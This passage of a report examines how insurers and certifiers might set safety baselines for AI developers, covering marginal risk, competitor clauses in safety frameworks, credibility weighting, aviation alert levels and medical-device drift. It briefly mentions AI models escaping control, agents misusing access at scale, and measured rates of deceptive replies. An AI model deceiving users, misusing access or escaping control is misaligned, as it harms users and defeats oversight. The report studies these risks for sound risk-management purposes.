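Honest cooperation causes the opposite problem. A developer that shares a new defence with its rivals lowers their incident rates, which makes its own baseline stricter. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic made some of the firmest commitments to share safety information with peers and governments, and a strict yardstick would penalise it for keeping them. AI developers also compete for the same users, unlike Shleifer's local monopolies. If one developer bans a fraudster who then moves to another, the second developer's incident rate rises and the first developer's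 baseline loosens, although the harm has only moved between them.

Stelling and colleagues provide a rough example of what a peer comparison rewards, though they compared written commitments rather than incidents. They scored 12 companies' safety frameworks (published policies on catastrophic risk) against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, so a company could beat most of its peers by scoring 20%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54% by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. This is a better target than the median because every commitment it requires is already in some company's framework, yet no company comes close to it overall.

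### Marginal risk

Developers themselves often assess a model by its *marginal risk*, which is the difference it makes relative to some reference:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the reference situation.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists four possible reference points: human performance on a task, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a reference point, is attractive because it is easier to measure than absolute risk. Nobody has a reliable figure for the absolute risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, but researchers can compare how far two groups get with a dangerous task when only one of them has the model.

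*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) describes two baselines. A *pre-AI baseline* leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

The pre-AI and post-AI baselines diverge further with every release. Suppose developers accept any model that raises the yearly risk of a serious attack by no more than 10% over its level just before release. If five developers each release two such models a year, and every model uses the full allowance, the risk after two years is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times its starting level. Each of the twenty releases adds a tolerable 10% against a post-AI baseline, but together they raise the risk by 573% against a pre-AI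 baseline.

Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, because each decision looks justified in isolation and people may not notice the total added risk. The 10% figure is invented, and some releases may add no risk or even help defenders. But a rule based only on the latest step would not stop the process at any level of total risk.

One weakness of a pre-AI baseline is that it can overstate how much risk each model adds. If five equally capable models are on the market, each looks responsible for the whole increase in risk since 2023, although withdrawing any one of them would change little. Adding the five figures would count the same increase five times.

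Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its asbestos, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. An insurer that priced liability by a developer's marginal contribution to harm could therefore badly underestimate claims.

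It makes sense to report both figures, the post-AI one for the effect of a single release and the pre-AI one as a running total. The 2025 paper recommends that developers at least state which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

### Competitor clauses in safety policies

Some developers let a competitor's conduct affect their own safeguards. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's threshold applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that matched a dangerous rival might fall outside it.

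The most detailed clause is in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting the framework by August, so the clause may be changed or removed.

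Anthropic has changed its position twice. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In February 2026 it restructured its policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from July) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to staying in line with the stricter measures when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading of the February version, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the company also plans to at least match competitors' strong safety measures, unless it makes a considerable effort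 and fails. A careful rival can therefore raise what Anthropic expects of itself, which the 2024 clause didn't provide for.

Reviewers differ on when Google DeepMind's framework began to take competitors into account. Stelling and colleagues write that the September 2025 version introduced risk relative to competitors as a reason for deployment decisions, and that the previous version had no such provision. Williams and colleagues quote a sentence from that previous version in which the company made its adoption of the protocols depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones. They report that the company removed the sentence in September but kept other references to competitors. The quoted sentence shows that the previous version already considered what others did, even if the September version was the first to apply this to deployment decisions.

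The companies' main reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to implement safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy had committed it to pause if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards in time. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Safeguards do use resources, though. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which a rival without such monitoring avoids.

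To use a competitor clause properly, a developer must correctly judge how capable a rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and whether weakening its own safeguards would increase total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models and safeguards, and that commercial pressure pushes them towards a convenient answer.

The last judgement also depends on the type of harm. A terrorist who already has access to one dangerous model may gain little from a second if he knows about the first, can easily switch to it, and wouldn't benefit from using both. The harm from bad health advice, by contrast, grows with the number of people who receive it. The risk of losing control also accumulates across models. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%.

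Under Shleifer's yardstick, a regulator compares a firm with the average of its peers. These competitor clauses allow the developer to make the comparison itself, and to make it with the weakest peer. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, but not by much on its own. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 60%, a cut to 61% would satisfy that condition and let through 39 times as many dangerous requests. OpenAI would have to rely on its other condition, about overall risk, to rule this out.

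European transport regulators use a relative standard that avoids this problem. Under a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so a bad competitor does not lower the standard.

The collective action argument may still be a sound reason for a developer to continue developing models, but it concerns whether releasing a model leaves the world better off, given what the developer's rivals are doing. An insurer needs to know what that model will cost in claims, and a worse rival doesn't reduce those claims. A certifier who accepted the argument would be certifying the developer on the grounds that a rival is more dangerous.

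### Fixed limits and capability thresholds

A fixed limit does not loosen when competitors behave badly. Safety engineers call it a *risk acceptance criterion*, which normally combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

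A simple limit gives a company no reason to improve once the company meets it. Many industries therefore add a principle called ALARP, under which a company must keep reducing a risk until it is either "as low as reasonably practicable" or low enough to need no further reduction.

A limit on catastrophes should apply per developer-year, as the British nuclear figure applies per plant-year, because AI usage is growing quickly. If a regulator instead applied the aviation figure to each agent-hour, a developer running 100 million agent-hours a year could expect one catastrophe a decade and still meet the standard. At a billion agent-hours a year, it could expect one every year.

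Frontier developers mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's account, Astra can, with suitable tools and access, find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them against a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI could establish this by testing the model, but it had no comparable way to measure how often such a model would cause a disaster.

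Capability thresholds are convenient, but they often reflect only whether harm is possible and leave out the circumstances that determine how likely it is, such as how many attackers there are and what they want. Ziosi and colleagues note that this makes it harder to justify any particular level of safeguards. Developers also use their thresholds differently, some to decide when to stop a release and others as steps towards stronger protection. Many developers leave out the safety margins that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for.

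Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and that none set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it was unclear what probability of such harm it would accept. If the damage is $100 billion, an annual probability of one in a thousand means an expected loss of $100 million a year, while one in a million means $100,000. Insurers can't price a policy, and certifiers can't call the risk acceptable, without choosing between such figures. A capability threshold can help decide when to demand better evidence, but it can't serve as the baseline because it doesn't specify an acceptable probability of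 harm.

### The human driver as a benchmark

Self-driving cars show that an outside benchmark can work well. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million fully autonomous miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Jang (2026) reports in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that the driverless cars had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Those were 88% and 92% fewer than the human benchmark, which implies about 75 and 25 claims for human drivers over the same distance.

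Much of the human fleet consists of older cars, so the researchers added a stricter comparison with recent models that have modern driver-assistance features. The expected number of claims fell to roughly 64 and 20, but Waymo's reductions barely changed, at 86% and 90%. This test is useful for any benchmark, because an AI system shouldn't get credit for outperforming technology that people are already replacing.

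Two injury claims is a small count, but the gap from the 25 expected is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval extends to about seven claims, still about 70% below 25. The size of the advantage depends on what is counted. Another study that Jang cites, covering 7.1 million Waymo miles, found 55% fewer crashes reported to police and 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries. Waymo also has an interest in the result. Deaths are much rarer than claims, and 25.3 million miles are too few to compare them.

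The comparison is possible because there is a large insurance record of human drivers doing the same activity. Insurers can count the same kind of claim for both groups, divide by the same unit and match the locations. Waymo can't influence the human record, so it can't make the target easier. A driverless taxi ride often replaces one with a human driver, so a lower claim rate should mean fewer crashes overall. Jang mainly addresses the harder problem of how to price insurance for such cars when they enter new cities or receive new software.

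Under the human benchmark, a company only has to be safer than people. A self-driving company whose cars had 20% fewer claims per mile than human drivers would pass, as Waymo does, even though its claim rate would be more than six times Waymo's. An insurer would charge the two companies very different premiums. A regulator might reasonably accept both at first and tighten the requirement later.

### What could replace the human driver for a general-purpose model?

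A general-purpose model does thousands of different jobs, so no single human benchmark covers it. For many of those jobs, the obvious comparison is with a person in the same occupation. Insurers already have claims records for doctors, lawyers and accountants, so they could compare an AI tax adviser's errors per thousand returns with an accountant's, provided the returns were similarly complicated.

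Comparing a model's error rate with a person's is a weaker guide to total harm than it is for driving, because much AI use adds to human activity instead of replacing it. If a model makes a fifth as many harmful errors per task as a person but does a hundred times as many tasks, it causes twenty times as much harm. Its errors are also more likely to cluster. An accountant who misunderstands a tax rule harms her own clients, while a model that gets the rule wrong may make the same mistake for everyone who asks. An insurer could use the human error rate to judge quality, but would still have to price the volume of tasks and the clustering of errors separately.

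For deliberate misuse, an attacker using the model should be compared with the same attacker working without it, which is a pre-AI baseline. Anthropic uses such a baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold concerns a model that lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Researchers can approximate that world by restricting a control group to older tools. The restriction becomes more artificial each year as people forget how they worked before AI, but it keeps the baseline from rising with each new release.

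An AI agent that misuses its access resembles a dishonest employee, and insurers have long sold cover against theft by employees. Their claims records could provide a rough benchmark for an agent with access to one company's accounts. The benchmark fails for a frontier model running as thousands of copies, because the copies could share a tendency to misuse access and act on it in thousands of places at once, which no employee could do.

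Loss of control over a highly capable system has no human record to serve as a baseline. A certifier would have to set a fixed limit per developer-year and compare it with an estimate based largely on expert judgement.

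## How is a baseline built from the developer's own record?

When an insurer or certifier has no human benchmark and too few comparable companies, it can still compare a developer with the developer's own past record. The Armilla policy did this very simply, using the chatbot's first test result as the baseline. When there are several periods of data, the baseline is usually some kind of average.

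Take an invented company, Developer A, whose AI agents write and run code. It has the same exposure every quarter, ten units, where a unit might be a million irreversible actions. Over eight quarters it records these numbers of serious incidents:

6, 4, 5, 7, 4, 30, 5, 3.

The total is 64, so the mean is 8 incidents a quarter, or 0.8 per unit of exposure.

### Rolling and weighted means

A *rolling mean* averages the most recent periods, dropping the oldest when a new one is added. If exposure varies, the insurer should divide total incidents by total exposure instead of averaging the quarterly rates, because averaging would give a quarter with little activity as much weight as a busy one.

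An *exponentially weighted mean* keeps every period but gives older ones less and less weight. After each quarter, the insurer calculates

new baseline = *α* × latest quarter + (1 − *α*) × old baseline,

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1. If *α* is 0.25, the latest quarter gets 25% of the weight, the one before it about 19% and the one before that about 14%.

For Developer A, starting the weighted mean at 6, the methods give quite different baselines:

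| Method | After quarter 5 | After quarter 6 | After quarter 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all quarters so far | 5.2 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| Rolling mean of four quarters | 5.0 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Exponentially weighted mean (*α* = 0.25) | 5.3 | 11.5 | 8.2 |

Most of the difference between the methods' results comes from the quarter with 30 incidents, and whether a baseline should include such a quarter is a separate question. The methods also differ in how that quarter's influence fades. Suppose Developer A has five incidents in each of the next two quarters. Its four-quarter mean is 10.75 after the first and 4.5 after the second, because the bad quarter has just left the window. The developer's target would therefore fall by more than half after an uneventful quarter, whereas the exponentially weighted mean falls gradually.

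Averaging over more quarters reduces the effect of luck on the baseline. If quarterly incident counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 8, a four-quarter average has a standard deviation of √(8/4) ≈ 1.4, and an eight-quarter average has a standard deviation of 1.0. But with a longer average, more of the data comes from AI models that the developer no longer runs.

### What a comparison with the past cancels out

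The main attraction of this kind of baseline is that the insurer doesn't have to find anyone comparable. A second advantage is that anything constant about the developer cancels out. Suppose that a fixed share *c* of the true incidents reaches Developer A's records. If its true incident rate was *r*₀ in the past and is *r*₁ now, then

recorded rate now / recorded rate in the past = *c r*₁ / *c r*₀ = *r*₁ / *r*₀.

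This removes the misleading gap between the two developers in the earlier example, whose reporting filters had capture rates of 12% and 26%. The effect of having unusually risky customers also cancels out, as long as they multiply the incident rate by a constant factor.

The cancellation fails as soon as the capture rate changes. If Developer A buys better monitoring and its capture rate goes from 12% to 26%, its recorded incidents will more than double even though its safety stays the same. The insurer therefore needs to know when the developer changed its monitoring, its incident definition or its customers, and, if possible, to run the old and new methods side by side for a while.

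### Alert levels in aviation

Aviation has well-developed rules for judging an organisation against its own history. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, asks airlines, airports and national authorities to track *safety performance indicators*, which are mostly incident rates. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) defines baseline safety performance as performance when measurement begins, from which progress is measured. In its example, an organisation has 100 runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway) per million movements in 2018 and wants to halve that rate by 2022, with intermediate targets of 78 for 2019 and 64 for 2020.

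A target is where the organisation would like to be. ICAO also describes *triggers* or alert levels, which mark where the record has become bad enough to need a decision. One method takes the mean of past periods and adds one, two or three standard deviations:

alert level = *μ* + *k* × *σ*, with *k* = 1, 2 or 3.

ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* gives an example with accident rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5 over four years. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the alert levels for the fifth year are 3.5, 4 and 4.5, which are one, two and three standard deviations above the mean. The Tanzanian aviation regulator, TCAA, describes a similar scheme for serious incidents per 1,000 flying hours, with a reset every year or two. Its sample target is a 5% improvement in each annual mean, which would cut the rate by about 40% over ten years.

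The first alert level is very sensitive. If the rates follow a normal distribution, a company whose safety hasn't changed will exceed it about 16% of the time and the second about 2%. In ICAO's example, two of the four past years lie exactly on the first alert level. Four years are also too few to estimate the spread well. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, the usual correction for a small sample, raises the standard deviation to 0.58 and the third alert level from 4.5 to 4.7.

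A more serious defect is that an erratic record can raise the alert levels, as it does for Developer A. After five quarters, its mean is 5.2 incidents and its standard deviation is 1.2, so the first alert level is 6.4. After all eight, the standard deviation is 8.4 and the alert levels are 16.4, 24.8 and 33.2. Sixteen incidents in a quarter would no longer prompt an investigation, although seven would have done so earlier. ICAO acknowledges that a more volatile history usually produces higher alert levels. This makes sense if the volatility is bad luck, but if it reflects poor control, the developer is allowed more incidents because it controlled them poorly.

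ICAO also warns that triggers work best with ample data. They were originally meant for purely technical systems such as aircraft engines and are less reliable where people interact with the technology. AI agents fall in between, because their logs can be as plentiful as engine data but their incidents depend on what users ask for and what attackers try. ICAO doesn't require a trigger for every indicator, and it treats a breach as a reason to investigate, not as proof of failure. An insurer could sensibly do the same by inspecting after an alert, but it would need stronger evidence to raise the premium.

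ICAO advises that two-year-old data may still be timely if an airline flies the same aircraft type on the same route, while week-old data may be useless if the aircraft type has left service. This test applies even more strongly to AI developers, whose records go out of date when they replace their models, however recent the incidents are.

Since the 2018 manual, ICAO has moved its material on data collection and analysis into the *Safety Intelligence Manual* and expanded it. For accident rates, ICAO has also used an adaptive moving average, because ordinary averages still retain much of the randomness in rare events.

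### Comparing a new model with its predecessor

AI developers publish something similar in *system cards*, the safety documents that accompany a new model. These often compare the new model's rate of misbehaviour with its predecessor's. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 4.8% of the older model o3's replies were deceptive in conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic, compared with 2.1% of GPT-5's when it reasoned before answering. The baseline here is a single figure, 4.8%, which the developer replaces at the next release.

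This comparison has one advantage over any that an airline can make, because a developer can run last year's model on this year's test, while an airline can't repeat last year's flights. If both models get the same prompts and grader, the difficulty of the test affects them equally. Changes in users and monitoring, which could distort Developer A's incident record, don't affect the comparison.

A system card reports misbehaviour per reply, though, so growth in use can cancel the improvement. If GPT-5 gave 2.3 times as many replies as o3, people would receive as many deceptive replies as before.

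The predecessor's rate can be a fairly good forecast, as OpenAI's test on GPT-5.4 showed, but mainly for types of misbehaviour whose rates change little. An insurer that relies on the predecessor's record should therefore check each type separately. Otherwise, a large fall in a common, harmless type could hide a rise in a rare, expensive one.

System cards are also hard to join into a longer record because developers change their tests between releases, sometimes for the good reason that the old tests are too easy for new models. If one card compares the second model with the first on one test, and the next card compares the third with the second on another, a reader can't tell how the third compares with the first. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way to show compliance with parts of the EU AI Act. It partly addresses this problem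 by requiring developers that sign it to tell the EU's AI Office how evaluation scores compare across versions of a model. An insurer could go further and require the developer to keep one old model available and test it alongside every new one.

### How much weight does the developer's own record deserve?

Developer A's mean of 8 incidents a quarter may owe something to luck. Suppose that its peers, with the same exposure, average 10. Is Developer A really 20% safer than they are? *Credibility theory*, the branch of actuarial mathematics behind experience rating, answers this by averaging the two figures:

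baseline = *Z* × own mean + (1 − *Z*) × peer mean.

The *credibility weight Z* is the share, from 0 to 1, that the developer's own record gets. In the standard version, which Hans Bühlmann and Erwin Straub published in 1970, it is

*Z* = *w* / (*w* + *K*).

Here *w* is the developer's total exposure. As Jang sets out, *K* is a ratio between two kinds of variation:

*K* = average variance within a developer / variance between developers' true rates.

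The numerator measures how much one developer's results vary, per unit of exposure, when its underlying risk hasn't changed. The denominator measures how much underlying risk differs between developers. *K* is large when results are noisy and developers are much alike, in which case a good record probably reflects luck. The smaller *K* is, the more trust the record deserves. *K* is the amount of exposure at which a developer's own record gets exactly half the weight.

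Developer A has eight quarters of ten units each, so *w* = 80. If *K* is also 80, then *Z* = 80/160 = 0.5 and the blended baseline is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 incidents a quarter. The weight grows quickly at first and then more slowly. If Developer A kept the same mean throughout, the results would be:

| Exposure so far | Quarters | *Z* | Blended baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.11 | 9.8 |
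| 40 | 4 | 0.33 | 9.3 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 160 | 16 | 0.67 | 8.7 |
| 320 | 32 | 0.80 | 8.4 |
| 720 | 72 | 0.90 | 8.2 |

Reaching a weight of 0.9 would take 18 years at constant exposure. A fast-growing AI company could reach it much sooner, but only if all its exposure concerned the same underlying risk.

The method protects both the developer and the insurer. With *Z* = 0.11, a new developer with no incidents in its first quarter gets a baseline of 8.9 instead of zero, which it would almost certainly exceed. A developer with 30 incidents in its first quarter gets a baseline of 12.2 instead of 30, so the insurer neither overcharges it for what may be bad luck nor gives it a target that is far too easy.

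Because the blended figure depends partly on peers, it brings back some of the difficulties of peer baselines. If Developer A's peers serve much riskier customers, for example, their mean of 10 is the wrong figure to blend with A's own record. An insurer should adjust the peer mean for such differences before blending, as far as its data allow.

### Why *K* is hard to estimate

Insurers of cars or workers can estimate *K* from thousands of policyholders. Jang shows how hard it is to estimate *K* from only a few risks, in an analysis of Waymo's driverless taxis that treats each city as a separate risk. The data are 648 crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026, covering an estimated 116 million miles. They include every crash in which the automated driving system was engaged, regardless of fault, so the crash rates are much higher than insurance claim rates.

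| City | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | *Z* | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The overall mean is 5.59, and the weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles. Austin's own rate is 45% higher than San Francisco's, but their blended rates are nearly the same because Austin has so few miles.

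This weight seems low for Austin, whose record contains 74 crashes. If crashes were independent and the risk in each city constant, a count of 74 would have a standard deviation of only 8.6, and at the overall mean rate Austin would have had about 41 crashes. The weight is low because the numerator of *K* is large. Jang estimated the variation within a city from differences between quarters and software versions, and these were far larger than Poisson variation would produce. If Poisson variation were the only variation within a city, the same city totals would give a *K* of about 0.7 million miles. Austin's weight would then be 0.91 and its blended rate 9.7, about 60% higher.

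The larger value of *K* makes sense if changes between versions are noise that makes the record less trustworthy, and the smaller one makes sense if such changes don't matter. For an AI developer that replaces its models several times a year, the choice of *K* could affect the premium more than any improvement in safety.

Similarly, an insurer can't tell from Developer A's *K* of 80 alone how much the true means in the group vary. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the true means differ little, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 incidents a quarter around the mean of 10. If every developer's results are as erratic as Developer A's, the standard deviation is about 3.

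The denominator is the bigger problem when there are few developers. Suppose an insurer knew the true incident rates of five developers and wanted to estimate how much such developers' rates vary in general. Even if the rates followed a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their variance would run from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. If the estimated *K* were 80, the true *K* could then be anywhere from about 10 to about 220, which would put Developer A's weight anywhere from 0.89 to 0.26.

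This hardly matters for Developer A, because its mean of 8 is close to the peer mean of 10 and the baseline stays between 8.2 and 9.5. For a developer with the same exposure and a mean of 20, the baseline could be 12.6 or 18.9. In practice the insurer doesn't know the true rates either, which widens the range further. The standard estimate of the variance between developers can also be negative, in which case actuaries set it to zero and give every developer the peer mean.

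Some evidence suggests that allowing for differences improves predictions. Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. A model with one common rate for all cities did far worse than models that let cities differ, with total log-likelihoods of −133 and about −28 (values nearer zero are better). The common-rate model pooled all the cities, although Jang describes the result as an improvement over "no pooling". The left-out city contributed no record of its own, so the test is more informative about predicting a newcomer's results than about how to weight an established developer's record.

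Software updates cause a further difficulty, because the Bühlmann–Straub formula treats each policyholder's underlying risk as constant. Jang therefore adds a separate term for each software version, but this can also lead to errors. The model's median forecast for a launch in Boston is 1.18 crashes per million miles, which is below the rate in every existing city and about a sixth of the rate in San Francisco, the city Boston most resembles. The forecast is probably this low because it leaves out a term that raises the rate about sixfold, the one for the software version behind about 99% of the crash records. An insurer who used the forecast to price that version in Boston would charge far too little.

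With five frontier developers, an insurer probably has to choose *K* by judgement. It should then write that value into the contract, along with a rule for which model versions count towards *w*, and show how the premium would change if *K* were halved or doubled.

### When a bad past earns an easy target

As with the Armilla policy, a baseline built from a developer's own record is lenient if that record starts out poor. A developer that cuts its incidents from 30 a quarter to 12 looks 60% better, while one that stays at 3 throughout gets no credit. A developer may even have a reason to keep its baseline lenient, a problem known as the ratchet effect.

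Medicare, the American public health insurer for older and some disabled people, has a hospital payment scheme meant to deal with this. It withholds 2% of participating hospitals' basic payments and redistributes the money according to their performance. On each measure, a hospital can earn *achievement points* for how it compares with a common standard and *improvement points* for how it compares with its own earlier results. Medicare counts the higher score.

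Let *x* be current performance and *s* the hospital's own past performance. The scheme also uses a threshold *T*, the median of all hospitals in an earlier period, and a benchmark *B*, the average of the best tenth. For a measure where lower is better, the formulas are

achievement = 9 × (*T* − *x*) / (*T* − *B*) + 0.5

improvement = 10 × (*s* − *x*) / (*s* − *B*) − 0.5.

Medicare rounds both to whole points. A hospital that reaches the benchmark gets 10 for achievement, one that is worse than the threshold gets 0, and nobody can get more than 9 for improvement. Applied to three invented AI developers, with a threshold of 10 incidents a quarter and a benchmark of 2, the formulas give:

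| Developer | Past incidents | Current incidents | Achievement | Improvement | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Reformed developer | 30 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Steady developer | 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The steady developer now gets the best score, which it would not get under a self-referencing baseline alone. But the reformed developer still beats Developer A despite having twice as many incidents, because the scheme lets a large improvement make up for a poor absolute result. Medicare can defend this because it gives weak hospitals a reason to try. An insurer would find it harder to justify, because twelve incidents cost it twice as much as six, whatever the developer's earlier record. It should charge for expected losses and treat any reward for improvement as a separate discount that it knowingly funds.

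A certifier should require a minimum achievement score and use improvement only to distinguish between developers that have passed. It would also have to base the threshold and benchmark on something other than current developers' scores. Medicare can calculate a median and a top tenth from thousands of hospitals, but five developers are too few to have a meaningful top tenth.

### Drift from one version to the next

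If a certifier approves each new version because it resembles the last, small losses of safety can also accumulate, much as small additions of risk did in the example of post-AI baselines. Testing may miss these losses because each one can be smaller than the test's margin of error.

A certifier can detect a gradual decline in safety more easily by comparing each new version of a model with the original than with its immediate predecessor. Suppose that a model fails 2% of safety prompts and that each new version fails a fifth more often than the last. On a test of 1,000 prompts, the first version fails about 20 and the second about 24. The difference between two such tests has a standard deviation of more than six, so the certifier could not distinguish this increase from chance. After five updates, the failure rate is 2% × 1.2⁵, or about 5%. A test of the same size would then show about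 50 failures against the original's 20, a gap that chance would very rarely produce.

For decades, section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let companies sell many kinds of medical device in the United States if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds them "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. The predicate may itself have been cleared because it resembled an earlier device. This chain can lead back to a device that was sold before the current system began in 1976 and that the FDA may never have tested for safety.

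The best-known failure is the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant. The FDA cleared it without a clinical trial, and its maker, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed a second operation. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry through dozens of devices going back more than five decades, including some that had gone out of use because they failed too often. Each step could look reasonable even though the chain as a whole offered little evidence that the final device was safe.

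A single case can't show how often this happens. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that 80 of the 113 device recalls (71%) that the FDA considered potentially serious or fatal from 2005 to 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k). Far more devices reach the market through 510(k) than through full approval, so the share alone doesn't show that they are riskier. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, concluded in 2011 that a process built on equivalence can't assess safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it.

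The lesson applies to AI as a warning about reasoning, but the failure rates do not carry over. New AI versions come out months apart rather than years, so drift has more chances to occur. But a certifier can easily test a new model against one from several versions back, while a comparable test of hip implants would take years and many patients.

### The EU Code's reference models

The EU's Code of Practice also lets developers rely on similarity, but it restricts which models they may compare a new one with. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose a "systemic risk" under the AI Act. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*, the chapter doesn't require its developer to get an independent outside evaluation before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards,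 or publish a summary of its safety report.

For a new model to qualify as similarly safe or safer on a particular risk, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about. The model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant capability benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, although the developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also have no known difference, for example in its safeguards, that could be expected to make the risk materially worse. The developer must allow a margin for measurement error.

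*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls this a "pretty broad ranging clause". Its example is a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it can rely on that work for all three. This is sensible because the smaller models are normally less capable, and three full assessments would mostly repeat one another.

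The definition of a reference model is the important provision against drift. A reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment process, the developer must have found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received the report. A model that used the exemptions has skipped parts of that process, so it apparently can't serve as the reference for the next one. The European Commission's text doesn't state this outright, but it refers to completing the "previously exempted" parts of the process if a model loses its exemption. On this reading, a developer must compare every exempted model directly with one that it has fully assessed, so small differences couldn't accumulate through a chain of comparisons the way they did with the hip implant.

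Under the Code, if a model loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference for the models that relied on it or to complete the work it skipped. Under 510(k), by contrast, a company could generally keep citing a predicate that had performed badly, unless the FDA had forced it off the market or a court had found it misbranded or adulterated. Six months is still a long time for an AI model, which may reach a large share of its users in that time.

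The Code makes an exception, similar to the American treatment of old devices, for models that were on the market before it appeared in July 2025. Such a model can be a reference without having gone through the full assessment, but the developer must still know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exception matters less each year, because the new model must be no more capable than the reference, and few new frontier models will be weaker than one from mid-2025. It could remain useful for small, cheap models, which may have very many users.

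The anchor also depends on the developer's judgement. The developer decides what level of risk is acceptable, carries out the assessment and concludes that the reference model passes, although the AI Office can examine its reasoning. If that conclusion was too generous, the error carries over to every model that relies on it. A certifier that borrowed the provision would do better to set the acceptable level itself and have an outside evaluator repeat the comparison with the reference model for every new version.

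## How far should a baseline be allowed to move in one period?

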